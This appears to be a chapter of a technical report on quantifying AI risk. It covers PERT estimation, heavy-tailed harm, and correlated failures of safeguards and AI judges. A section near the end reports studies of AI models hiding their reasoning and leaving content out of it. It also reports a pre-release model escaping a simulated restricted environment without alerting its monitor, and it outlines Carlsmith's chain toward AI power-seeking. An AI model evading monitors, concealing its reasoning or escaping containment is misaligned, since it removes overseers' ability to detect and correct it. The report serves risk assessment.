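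AI risk assessors are unlikely to have inputs that accurate. The maximum, or pessimistic estimate, of a pathway's probability is the hardest input for them to supply, and it could easily be too low by a factor of ten. The PERT formula gives the maximum a weight of one-sixth, so any error in it changes the mean by a sixth as much. For a pathway with a minimum of 0, a peak at 0.2 per cent and a maximum of 2 per cent, the mean is 0.47 per cent, of which the maximum contributes 0.33 percentage points. If the maximum should have been 20 per cent, the mean should have been 3.5 per cent.

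*A distributionally robust analysis of the program evaluation and review technique* (Roos and den Hertog, 2021) offers a good defence of PERT for schedules, concluding that the beta assumption does little damage. Roos and den Hertog considered every possible distribution with a given minimum, maximum and mean for each task, and calculated the latest average finish date that any of them could produce. Across a large set of test projects, with durations that could vary by up to 15 per cent, this date was less than 1 per cent later than PERT's on average, and never more than 3 per cent later.

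The result depends on knowing the limits and the mean, and it concerns an average. A harm that lies between 0 and 100 and has a mean of 1 could be 1 every time, or it could be 100 with a probability of 1 per cent and 0 otherwise. An assessor who cares only about the average can treat the two cases alike, but a harm of 100 is possible only in the second.

### Percentiles in place of end points

Nobody can observe the longest time a task could take. eCampusOntario reports that planners therefore commonly use the 95th percentile, the time a task has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding. This percentile is easier to estimate, but a planner who enters it as the maximum leaves out the worst 5 per cent of outcomes.

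Keefer and Bodily (1983), in *Three-Point Approximations for Continuous Random Variables*, measured the errors that such choices cause. They took 78 beta distributions of different shapes, gave each formula exact inputs, and compared its results with the true mean and variance (the square of the standard deviation). The original PERT formula, which uses the true end points, gave a mean that was wrong by 42 per cent on average and nearly always too high, and a variance that was several times too large. Many of the distributions had almost all their probability in a small part of the range, so their end points were a poor guide to typical values.

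An assessor therefore can't protect the tail by choosing a very high maximum. With a maximum of 100 per cent, the pathway that peaks at 0.2 per cent would have a PERT mean of 16.8 per cent, which nobody who gave the original estimate would believe.

Putting the 5th and 95th percentiles into the PERT formula instead of the end points reduced the average error to 6 per cent, but the mean could now be as much as 24 per cent too low. The weights in the formula have to change along with the inputs. The best formula in the test was one based on earlier work by Pearson and Tukey:

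mean = 0.63 × median + 0.185 × (5th percentile + 95th percentile)

Keefer and Bodily tested a formula that uses the median, the value that the quantity is equally likely to be above or below. The formula was never wrong by as much as 0.1 per cent. They also tested a triangular distribution that ended at the 5th and 95th percentiles. Its mean was almost exact, but its variance was less than half the true variance because it left out both tails.

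Other researchers reached similar conclusions. *Estimating the Mean and Variance of Subjective Distributions in PERT* argues that there is no prior reason to expect a task's duration to follow a beta distribution, and offers formulas that depend less on the distribution's shape. *Better Estimation of PERT Activity Time Parameters* recommends three-point formulas that are far more accurate than PERT's and use inputs people can judge more reliably. A more recent analysis, *Determining the Accuracy of the Triangular and PERT Distributions*, finds that both distributions produce significant errors and that distributions based on the median tend to fit better than those based on the most likely value.

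Percentile formulas work less well for very lopsided quantities. Keefer and Bodily tested their formula on lognormal distributions, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a normal curve. A lognormal has no upper limit and suits quantities that might be several times higher or lower than expected. When the logarithm had a standard deviation of 0.5, the formula's mean was almost exact and its variance was 6 per cent too low. With a standard deviation of 1.4, the mean was 6 per cent too low and the variance was 70 per cent too low.

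The second case matches a pathway with a median of 0.2 per cent and a 95th percentile of 2 per cent. Keefer and Bodily warned against using three-point formulas for distributions this skewed and for decisions that depend on whether a quantity passes a critical level, and both warnings apply to catastrophic risk.

### How the nine cyber models work

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) describes the nine cyber models mentioned earlier and their results. The models come from SaferAI, a research group that works on managing AI risk, and co-authors from universities, think tanks and security companies. The simplest model covers amateurs sending fraudulent emails, and the most advanced covers a state's hackers stealing secrets. Others cover sabotage of infrastructure and ransomware, which locks a victim's files until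 the victim pays. Like the scenario models described earlier, all nine multiply attempts, probability of success and damage, but they split attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes.

The modellers take the steps of an attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts hackers' methods into 14 "tactics", such as getting into a network or moving from one computer to another. A tactic becomes a step in the model only if failing at it would stop the attack. Each step's probability is conditional on the previous step having succeeded.

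The modellers first estimate every factor for a world where AI gives attackers no real help. They use past incidents and published statistics, and a cybersecurity expert reviews each model. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, tested this review by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities in a model, along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. The test involved only one reviewer, but it suggests that a reviewer would catch at least the obvious mistakes.

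To add AI to the model, the modellers connect each factor to a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for testing AI systems. Cybench has 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The modellers rank the tasks by difficulty and choose about five from each benchmark. For each one, they ask an expert what value a factor would have if this were the hardest task the attackers' AI could do. They use the answers to convert a benchmark score into an estimate of risk.

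They report results for two levels of ability. The "state of the art" level reflects October 2025, when the best AI systems solved 55 per cent of Cybench and 12.5 per cent of BountyBench. At the "saturated" level, AI can do every task. AI systems have improved so much since October 2025 that the saturated level is probably the better guide to today's systems. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so their scores are only weakly linked to the risk from fraudulent emails.

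The modellers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts worked on only one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small firms. A full set was 50 estimates per expert, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of ability. The experts first made their estimates alone, then discussed their reasons in a meeting led by people with strong forecasting records, and then estimated everything again.

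For each estimate, an expert gave four numbers: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. Letting experts choose their own confidence level is meant to reduce overconfidence, compared with asking everyone for, say, a 90 per cent interval.

A study like this takes weeks or months, so for the other eight models the modellers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, instead of human experts. They had it answer as five invented specialists, including one who tests companies' defences by breaking into their systems. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

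Next, a computer fits a distribution to each set of answers. Probabilities get a beta distribution that runs from 0 to 1. Numbers of attackers and attempts, and amounts of damage, get a PERT distribution that peaks at the expert's best guess.

The PERT distribution extends beyond the expert's "highest plausible value", because the computer sets the minimum and maximum so that the curve matches the expert's interval and confidence. Suppose an expert's best guess for the damage is $1 million, with 90 per cent confidence that it lies between $0.3 million and $5 million. If the remaining 10 per cent is split evenly between the two sides, a PERT distribution from about zero to $9 million fits these answers. The curve gives a 5 per cent chance of damage above the expert's highest plausible value of $5 million, but no chance of damage above $9 million.

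Finally, each run of a Monte Carlo simulation picks one expert at random and draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, so an expert who is pessimistic about one factor can remain pessimistic about the rest. The results form a mixture of the nine experts' views.

### What the experts and the language model estimated

The experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as they imagined more capable AI, while that about probabilities stayed much the same. Murray and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because probabilities can't go above 1, which limits how far apart two experts can be.

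Human estimates of total risk became steadily heavier-tailed as AI ability increased, meaning that extreme values became more likely relative to the spread of the middle half of the results. The mean was higher than three-quarters of the simulated values. A mixture of experts' estimates can easily produce this pattern. If eight experts put a quantity at 1 and the ninth puts it at 100, the mean is 12, far above eight of the nine estimates. Such a tail reflects disagreement between experts as well as each expert's own doubt.

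The language model's estimates of probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average and never more than 15 per cent away. Its estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70 per cent. These differences multiply together, so the human experts predicted an increase in total risk that was in some cases more than ten times the language model's. The specialists it simulated also agreed with one another more than the humans did, and the tail of their estimates did not grow steadily as AI became more capable.

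Nobody knows whether the humans or the language model were more accurate, but eight of the nine models rely entirely on the language model. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their totals may be systematically too low.

Two of those models show how a shortened tail can distort a result. For state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large firms, the estimated risk fell when attackers gained access to the AI of October 2025. The rationale generated by the language model was that unreliable tools might hinder the attackers. But Murray and colleagues noticed that the original estimates without AI had wide, lopsided intervals, which the language model often replaced with much narrower, more symmetrical ones. This removed part of the long upper tail, which also lowered the mean. A reader who saw only the totals might conclude that AI had made these attacks less dangerous.

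### What the upper limit leaves out

Murray and colleagues chose beta and PERT distributions partly because a fixed range rules out impossible values. This is a good reason for probabilities, which cannot exceed 100 per cent, but damage has no such upper limit. In the example above, the $9 million limit comes from fitting a curve, and the expert never said that $10 million was impossible.

Three distributions of harm illustrate how much the choice of curve matters. All have a 95th percentile of 5, in any unit. The first is the PERT distribution from 0 to 9 with its peak at 1. The second is a lognormal with a median of 1. The third is the same as the lognormal up to 5, but then follows a power law, in which the chance of exceeding x is

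0.05 × (x/5)^(−1.2)

Under this power law, each tenfold increase in harm makes the harm about 16 times less likely.

| Distribution | Mean | Chance of more than 5 | Chance of more than 50 | Chance of more than 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERT from 0 to 9, peak at 1 | 2.2 | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| Lognormal, median 1 | 1.6 | 5% | 3 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Power-law tail, exponent 1.2 | 2.7 | 5% | 3 in 1,000 | 2 in 10,000 |

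The means of the lognormal, power-law and PERT distributions are within a factor of two of each other, and the PERT mean is higher than the lognormal mean. But the probability of harm above 50 is about 100 times higher under the power law than under the lognormal, and it is zero under any PERT distribution that ends below 50. An expert's interval could fit any of the three reasonably well, so the estimated probability of a very large harm depends almost entirely on which curve the modeller picks.

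A heavy enough tail affects the mean too. With the power law, harms above 50 happen only three times in a thousand but contribute about a third of the mean, compared with about 0.1% with the lognormal. If the power law's exponent were 1 or less, the mean would be infinite, so no average of past losses could reliably predict future ones.

The cut-off restricts total damage less than it restricts a single factor. If the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per attack can each reach nine times their most likely value, their product can reach 729 times its central value. But a simulation will rarely draw all three extremes at once, and a single disastrous attack wouldn't need many attackers or attempts.

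Murray and colleagues think that damage per attack probably has a fat tail, in which rare disasters make up a large part of the expected harm, and they recommend modelling such tails separately. In the methodology paper, they say that their approach probably underestimates total risk when damage has a fat tail. They are relying on judgement here, since they don't fit a tail to records of losses. Such records would be hard to use because victims often hide attacks to protect their reputations and criminals mostly publicise their successes.

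Without good data, an assessor who models the tail separately has to guess the exponent. Changing it from 1.2 to 2 would lower the chance of harm above 50 from 3 in 1,000 to 5 in 10,000. That sixfold difference is a weakness, but publishing the exponent lets critics dispute it, whereas they could easily overlook a fitted maximum.

Uncertainty about average harm is also different from variation in harm from year to year. The nine models produce a distribution for average yearly damage. An average of $10 million could mean $10 million every year, or $10 billion once every thousand years and nothing in between. Someone could be certain of the average without knowing which of these was true.

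Modellers could separate uncertainty about the averages from chance variation in a year's attacks by nesting one simulation inside another. The outer simulation would draw a possible set of averages, and the inner one would draw a year's attacks from that set. The result would be an exceedance probability, the chance that harm in a year is greater than a stated level. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that some decision-makers may prefer this measure, but they left out the extra layer, along with lognormal curves, to keep their first models simple.

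### The five pathways with uncertain probabilities

A pathway's probability has a natural ceiling, so a beta distribution might seem safer here. The table shows three ways to describe a pathway with a central estimate of 0.2 per cent a year and a high estimate of 2 per cent. In the PERT distribution, 0.2 per cent is the most likely value and 2 per cent is the maximum. In the other two distributions, they are the median and the 95th percentile.

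| Distribution of the pathway's yearly probability | Mean | Chance that it is above 0.5% | Chance that it is above 2% | Chance that it is above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERT on 0, 0.2 and 2 | 0.47% | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Beta from 0 to 100% | 0.50% | 31% | 5% | About 1 in 70,000 |
| Lognormal | 0.53% | 26% | 5% | About 1 in 400 |

Ending the curve at 2 per cent reduces the tail far more than the mean. The PERT mean is only 12 per cent below the lognormal mean, partly because two errors offset each other. The PERT curve leaves out everything above 2 per cent, but it also treats the median as the peak. This second error shifts the rest of the curve upwards, so its median is about 0.4 per cent. The PERT curve therefore gives a higher probability than the lognormal that the pathway alone exceeds the developer's tolerance of 0.5 per cent. An assessor who compared the two curves only at that level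 might think PERT was the more cautious choice.

The beta distribution from 0 to 100 per cent allows every possible value, but it makes a probability above 10 per cent nearly 200 times less likely than the lognormal does. Even without the artificial limit, a distribution can therefore give too little weight to high probabilities. The lognormal gives about 5 chances in a million to impossible probabilities above 100 per cent, but an assessor can remove these without noticeably changing the rest of the curve.

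Adding up the five pathways gives a mean risk of 2.3 per cent a year with the PERT curves and 2.7 per cent with the lognormals. The PERT total can never exceed 10 per cent, whereas each lognormal pathway has about a 1 in 400 chance of exceeding 10 per cent by itself. A developer relying on the PERT curves would have to tell a regulator that the yearly risk was certain to be below 10 per cent, although no expert had claimed to be certain of this.

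### When the experts' intervals are too narrow

All these curves depend on the experts' intervals, which may be too narrow. Keefer and Bodily note that people find the 5th and 95th percentiles harder to judge than values near the middle. The four-question method was developed because experts tend to be overconfident, but it only reduces their overconfidence and doesn't eliminate it.

A modest error in an expert's percentile can matter more than the choice of curve. Suppose the expert's 95th percentile of 2 per cent is really the 90th percentile, so the true probability has a 10 per cent chance of being higher. With a lognormal and the same median, the mean rises from 0.53 to about 1.0 per cent, and the chance that the pathway's probability exceeds 10 per cent rises from about 1 in 400 to about 1 in 70. Switching from PERT to a lognormal raised the mean by much less.

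Murray and colleagues looked for signs of overconfidence by checking whether experts whose best guesses were far from the group's average also gave wider intervals, since an expert who knows that others disagree has a reason to be less certain. The nine experts scored between 0.08 and 0.8, with an average of 0.38, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means that the widest intervals always went with the most unusual guesses. Some experts apparently adjusted for disagreement and others hardly did. The test can't show whether the intervals were wide enough, because the whole group could be wrong together, as Murray and colleagues point out.

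The wording of the question can help a little. Murray and colleagues ask for a best guess and treat it as the peak of the curve, citing research that people naturally report the value they think most likely. Keefer and Bodily prefer to ask for the median, because an assessor can check it by asking whether the expert would be equally willing to bet on a higher or a lower value. The same check works for other percentiles. An expert who gives 2 per cent as a 95th percentile should think the true figure is 19 times as likely to be below 2 per cent as above it, and an expert who hesitates to bet at those odds should widen the interval.

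## Allowing for errors that the estimates share

PERT planners treat the delays of the tasks on a path as unrelated. Suppose a path has ten tasks, each with a standard deviation of two weeks. If the delays are unrelated, the whole path has a standard deviation of 6.3 weeks. If one engineer's optimism makes all ten overrun together, it is 20 weeks. For n tasks that each have standard deviation σ, with correlation ρ between every pair,

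standard deviation of the path = σ√(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

A correlation of 0.3 gives about 12 weeks, nearly twice the PERT figure. Ballesteros-Pérez lists correlation between tasks among the features that the original PERT lacked. But correlation between parallel paths reduces merge bias. A planner who ignores shared delays may therefore be too optimistic or too pessimistic, depending on where in the network the delays fall, and the same is true of someone who ignores shared errors when combining AI risk estimates.

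### Failing together and being misjudged together

Suppose a company protects an AI system with three safeguards. If a power cut takes all three offline, they fail together because of a common cause. Now suppose the company measured all three with the same unrealistic test. The safeguards may still fail at unrelated moments, but the test has made all three estimates of their failure rates too low.

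Three safeguards that share a power supply can all fail in one power cut, and an assessor could overlook this even while knowing exactly how often each one fails. Giving the safeguards separate power supplies fixes this problem. If the assessor estimated all three failure rates with the same misleading test, redesigning the safeguards wouldn't correct the estimates, but a better test or a long enough record of real use would reveal the mistake. Either problem makes all three safeguards more likely to fail at once than the assessor thinks.

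### Why the structure decides the direction

For two events with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ,

P(both) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

P(at least one) = p₁ + p₂ − P(both)

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the first formula to study pairs of language models that check the same claims. If one model is wrong on 10 per cent of claims and the other on 5 per cent, both are wrong on 0.5 per cent when their errors are independent, and on 5 per cent, ten times as many, when their errors overlap as much as possible.

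The second formula subtracts the chance of both events, so anything that raises that chance lowers the chance of at least one event by the same amount. In the example, the chance that at least one model is wrong falls from 14.5 to 10 per cent.

If the events are pathways to catastrophe, the assessor needs the chance that at least one occurs, and assuming independence overstates that chance when the pathways tend to occur together. If the events are failures of safeguards that back each other up, the assessor needs the chance that all of them fail, which assuming independence understates when they tend to fail together. The second error can be far larger. If two events each have a probability of 0.2 per cent and always occur together, the chance of at least one is about half what independence implies, while the chance of both is 500 times as high.

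### One cause that disables several safeguards

Nuclear engineers have dealt with this problem for decades, because reactors rely on duplicate equipment. Jackson and colleagues trace the first large-scale use of fault trees, diagrams of how smaller failures combine into a disaster, to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. When that study's analysts couldn't tell how closely two failures were linked, they compromised by multiplying the joint probability if the failures were independent by the joint probability if they were completely dependent, then taking the square root. For three safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time, this puts the chance of all three failing together at √(0.001 × 0.1), or 1 per cent.

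The beta-factor method, also from the 1970s, replaces the compromise with an estimate. Beta (β) is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause affecting all the similar components at once. If each of n components fails with probability q,

P(all fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

With the same three safeguards, if a common cause produces a tenth of each one's failures, it makes all three fail together 1 per cent of the time. Otherwise, each safeguard fails independently 9 per cent of the time, and all three do so 0.07 per cent of the time. The total is 1.07 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent if all the failures were independent.

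Adding safeguards soon stops helping if their failures are correlated. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten layers of protection that each fail 10 per cent of the time. All ten fail together once in 10 billion times if they are independent, and 10 per cent of the time if they are perfectly correlated. The table shows that a little dependence is enough to lose most of the benefit.

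| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.00% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1.00% |

A company with three safeguards would gain almost nothing from adding a fourth, but halving the share of failures with a common cause would cut the chance that all three fail from 1.07 to 0.59 per cent.

Assuming independence still understates the risk when a system has several pathways, even though dependence between pathways lowers the chance that at least one opens. Suppose five pathways each have three such safeguards, and an attacker tries all five. If every failure is independent, the chance that at least one pathway opens is 0.5 per cent. With a β of 10 per cent on each pathway, the chance is 5.2 per cent if the pathways are independent of one another. If the five pathways always opened together, it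 would be 1.07 per cent, still about twice the figure for full independence.

The beta-factor method assumes that a shared cause disables every component. A more detailed variant, the alpha-factor method, uses separate shares for causes that disable two components, three components and so on. Analysts estimate these shares from records of equipment failures at many plants, but AI developers have no such records. Attackers will also look for weaknesses that several safeguards share, so a β measured from accidental failures could be much too low. Jackson and colleagues add that classical risk assessment assumes engineers can identify most kinds of failure in advance, which is a poor fit for AI systems that can fail in ways that hide their errors.

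Nuclear analysts are also wary of multiplying many human error probabilities together. If an accident requires several mistakes by the same crew, the product can be implausibly small. US guidance therefore recommends a minimum for the combined probability, and analysts need a specific justification to go below it. An AI assessor could adopt the same rule for safeguards that depend on staff at one company noticing a problem and acting on it.

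### One mistake behind several estimates

Now suppose nothing physical connects the three safeguards, but the company isn't sure that its tests were realistic. With probability 0.9 the tests were sound and each safeguard fails 1 per cent of the time. With probability 0.1 the tests were misleading and each fails 50 per cent of the time. The average failure rate is

(0.9 × 0.01) + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.059

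An assessor who cubes this average gets about 0.02 per cent. The right calculation cubes the failure rate in each case before averaging:

(0.9 × 0.01³) + (0.1 × 0.5³) = 0.0125

The probability of joint failure is therefore 1.25 per cent, about 61 times the assessor's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the case where the tests were misleading. A fourth safeguard measured by the same tests would only halve the risk, whereas the assessor would expect a 17-fold reduction. Finding out whether the tests were realistic would be far more useful than adding that safeguard.

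The same uncertainty has the opposite effect across repeated attacks. If the tests were misleading, all three safeguards fail on one attempt in eight, so an attacker who tries 100 times almost certainly gets through, whereas if the tests were sound, the attacker is almost certainly stopped. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 10 per cent. An assessor who treated the safeguards as independent would get 2 per cent. One who correctly put the chance of success on a single attempt at 1.25 per cent, but treated the 100 attempts as independent, would get 72 per cent. Whether the tests were realistic is a single fact that applies to every safeguard and every attempt, so the assessor has to calculate the chance of at least one success separately for each case, and then average the two results according to how likely each case is.

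George Apostolakis and Stan Kaplan described the nuclear version of this mistake in *Pitfalls in Risk Calculations* (1981). Suppose a plant has two identical valves, and analysts estimate the failure probability of both from the same data. If the data make one valve look too reliable, they make the other look too reliable as well. The chance that both fail is q², where q is the uncertain failure probability, and its average is

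mean of q² = (mean of q)² + variance of q

Analysts who treat the two estimates as unrelated leave out the variance. Nuclear analysts call the link between the estimates the state-of-knowledge correlation. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, covers it in its guidance on uncertainty.

A simulation corrects the error only if it draws one value of q in each run and uses it for both valves. Deng (2018) points out that if analysts ignore the correlation, the simulation's average comes out about the same as putting average inputs straight into the formula. Ignoring the correlation can also mislead analysts before the main calculation. They usually discard combinations of failures that look too rare to matter, and some look rare only because the analysts assumed independence.

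The correction grows with the uncertainty in the estimate. If q follows a lognormal distribution whose 95th percentile is three times its median, including the correlation raises the average chance that both valves fail by a factor of 1.6. If the 95th percentile is ten times the median, as in the five-pathway example, the factor is about 7. The correction may be small enough for a nuclear engineer with good data to neglect, but not for an AI assessor whose estimate could be off by a factor of ten.

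The AI risk models described earlier mostly assume independent inputs, although Murray and colleagues preserve some of the dependence by sampling one expert at a time. Their method doesn't account for a mistake that all the experts make, such as trusting the same unrealistic benchmark.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Developers increasingly use one AI model to check another, so it matters whether different models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. In another set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent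 of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random.

Some of this agreement probably reflects the questions, since a tempting wrong answer would attract people too. More worryingly, accurate models agreed on wrong answers more than inaccurate ones did, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

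Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel of models gains from its size. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. For k judges with average correlation φ, the number of independent judges who would be equally informative is

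effective judges = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

For this panel the answer is 2.2. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. A typical model was wrong on about a third of the pairs, so all nine shared roughly a sixth of its errors. As a rough guide, this corresponds to a β of 16 per cent. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time, although nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all agree on a wrong answer.

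Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so some of these errors may be defensible readings. Sorting the pairs into three levels of difficulty accounted for only 7 per cent of the panel's shortfall in accuracy, and sorting them into ten accounted for 13.5 per cent. Sentences may also be confusing in ways that this sorting doesn't capture.

The experiment by Gorbett and colleagues is closer to the way developers use one model to oversee another. They gave true and false claims to 15 open models and counted how often two models accepted the same false claim. This happened for 13 per cent of false claims when they used the models' written answers, and for 9 per cent when they used simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. The classifiers did better because they were more accurate, although their errors were just as correlated.

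Choosing models from different families helped little. With one type of classifier, it reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, shared acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. A developer who picks a less accurate checker for variety may therefore miss more errors.

More accurate models can make fewer shared errors and still fit the assumption of independence less well. Suppose two models each have an error rate of 10 per cent, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. They are wrong together 3.7 per cent of the time, which is 3.7 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. If better versions have an error rate of 5 per cent and a correlation of 0.5, they are wrong together 2.6 per cent of the time, which is more than ten times the rate expected under independence.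 Oversight has improved, but an assessor who multiplies the error rates now understates the risk by a larger factor.

Gorbett and colleagues also detected some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave each model pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so if two models accept both, they share an error. But if both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, the method can't distinguish them from two models that are right. It therefore gives a minimum for shared error but no useful maximum.

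None of these experiments measured whether AI monitors miss the same attacks, so an assessor shouldn't put a correlation from sentence-judging straight into a safety case. But the results do make zero correlation a poor default, and a developer who claims that two AI checkers are independent should have to prove it.

### Conditions that defeat several safety methods

Dung and Mai looked for weaknesses shared by seven methods of preventing misalignment, including training on human ratings, training on ratings by another AI model, and having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. They then listed seven conditions under which a method might fail, such as a sudden jump in ability, or a model that learns early in training to pretend to be aligned.

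They judged that three methods that take few resources to apply to current models share five of the seven weaknesses. Six of the seven methods could fail if a model behaved well in training but generalised dangerously to new situations. Debate and *representation engineering*, which directly changes a model's internal activity, were more complementary. Each covered most of the other's weaknesses, but both could still fail through dangerous generalisation.

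These results don't provide a correlation, because a shared weakness means only that two methods have some chance of failing under the same condition. Two researchers identified the shared weaknesses by reasoning about the methods, without experiments. They left out monitoring and safety tests, which they thought might fail in different ways from training methods and so add real protection.

Monitoring has since developed its own shared weakness. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically have one advanced AI model watch another by reading its actions and its written reasoning. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

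The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for previously tested models was about six minutes. It also reported that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

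In another test, AISI asked models to escape from a simulated restricted environment while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest environment, 45 per cent of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The model refused to take part in 64 per cent of trials, and it was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated actions. The test shows that watching actions alone is an imperfect backup when the reasoning is hidden, but for these reasons it doesn't measure how often a released model would escape.

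Hidden reasoning weakens several kinds of evidence at once. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into audits before release, monitoring during use and investigation after incidents. A safety case might cite all three as separate evidence, but each is less reliable if the model's reasoning no longer reveals its plans. Suppose an audit and a monitoring system each leave 10 per cent doubt about whether a model is safe. The combined doubt is 1 per cent if the two doubts are independent, but the beta-factor formula gives 5.25 per cent if half of each doubt is the same worry about hidden reasoning.

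Assessors often won't know how much of the doubt is shared. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest repeating the calculation under different assumptions about dependence and investigating further if the answer changes a lot. Here it changes by a factor of five, so an assessor would need to find out what each piece of evidence relies on before using the lower figure.

### Multiplying a long chain of steps

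The steps of a pathway to harm resemble safeguards in one respect, which is that all of them must occur for the harm to happen. Positive dependence between the steps therefore raises the risk. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith produced the best-known calculation of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He divided the argument that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070 into six premises, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

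1. Developers will be able to build AI systems with advanced abilities that can plan and act strategically (65 per cent).
2. They will have strong incentives to do so (80 per cent).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but are still attractive to use (40 per cent).
4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that do great damage (65 per cent).
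5. This will grow until humanity permanently loses power (40 per cent).
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential (95 per cent).

The product is about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a common misuse of such chains the "multiple-stage fallacy". One of his examples is a 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. At 50 per cent for each stage, the chance of winning was about 2 per cent. Trump won, and although one surprising result doesn't prove a forecast wrong, the method could have made this one too low. A candidate who had survived four stages would probably be much stronger than the forecaster first thought, and so more likely than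 not to survive the fifth.

A simple model shows how large the error can be. Suppose there is an even chance that the world is dangerous, in which case each of six steps has a 90 per cent chance, or fairly safe, in which case each has a 30 per cent chance. Each step considered alone has a 60 per cent chance, and multiplying six of these gives 4.7 per cent. But the correct answer is

(0.5 × 0.9⁶) + (0.5 × 0.3⁶) = 0.27

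The chain rule gives the same 27 per cent if the assessor revises each probability on the assumption that the previous steps have occurred. The probabilities should then be about 60, 75, 84, 88, 89 and 90 per cent, because each step that occurs is evidence that the world is dangerous. People who imagine the steps one at a time may forget to revise the probabilities.

Yudkowsky also thinks that people hesitate to give any step a probability close to 100 per cent. If all six steps were almost certain, an assessor who never went above 90 per cent for any step would put the whole chain at 53 per cent at most.

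Defenders can reply that Carlsmith states each probability as conditional on the earlier premises, so the formula is correct and any mistake must lie in particular numbers. The numbers also don't have to rise along the chain, because Carlsmith's premises concern different matters, whereas every step in the simple model depends on the same fact about the world. For example, knowing whether developers have an incentive to build a system is little help in judging whether humans could regain control of it. A critic therefore has to explain which probability is too low and why.

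Small corrections can still add up. Raising the probabilities of the third, fourth and fifth premises by ten percentage points each would increase Carlsmith's product from 5.1 to 9.3 per cent. An assessor could make an error that large without any single estimate looking unreasonable.

Another reply is that a low product is sometimes right. Many plans fail because they need several uncertain things to go well, and people tend to overestimate the chance that they all will. If calling a chain a fallacy were enough to reject it, nobody could show that a complicated story was unlikely.

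The estimate also depends on which outcome the assessor divides into steps. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), the AI researcher Nate Soares argues that a good outcome requires many things to go right, while any of several failures is enough for disaster. An assessor who splits the good outcome into six steps at 80 per cent each gets a 26 per cent chance of safety, which implies a 74 per cent chance of disaster. Reluctance to assign high probabilities to the steps lowers the estimated chance of disaster in Carlsmith's chain, but lowers the estimated chance of safety in this one.

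Assessors can turn this into a check by estimating both chains separately. If the chance of catastrophe comes to 5 per cent and the chance of avoiding it to 26 per cent, the two estimates contradict each other, because they should add up to 100 per cent. The check exposes a bias that assessors would miss if they multiplied only one chain, however carefully, though it doesn't show which chain is wrong.

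### The five pathways with a shared error

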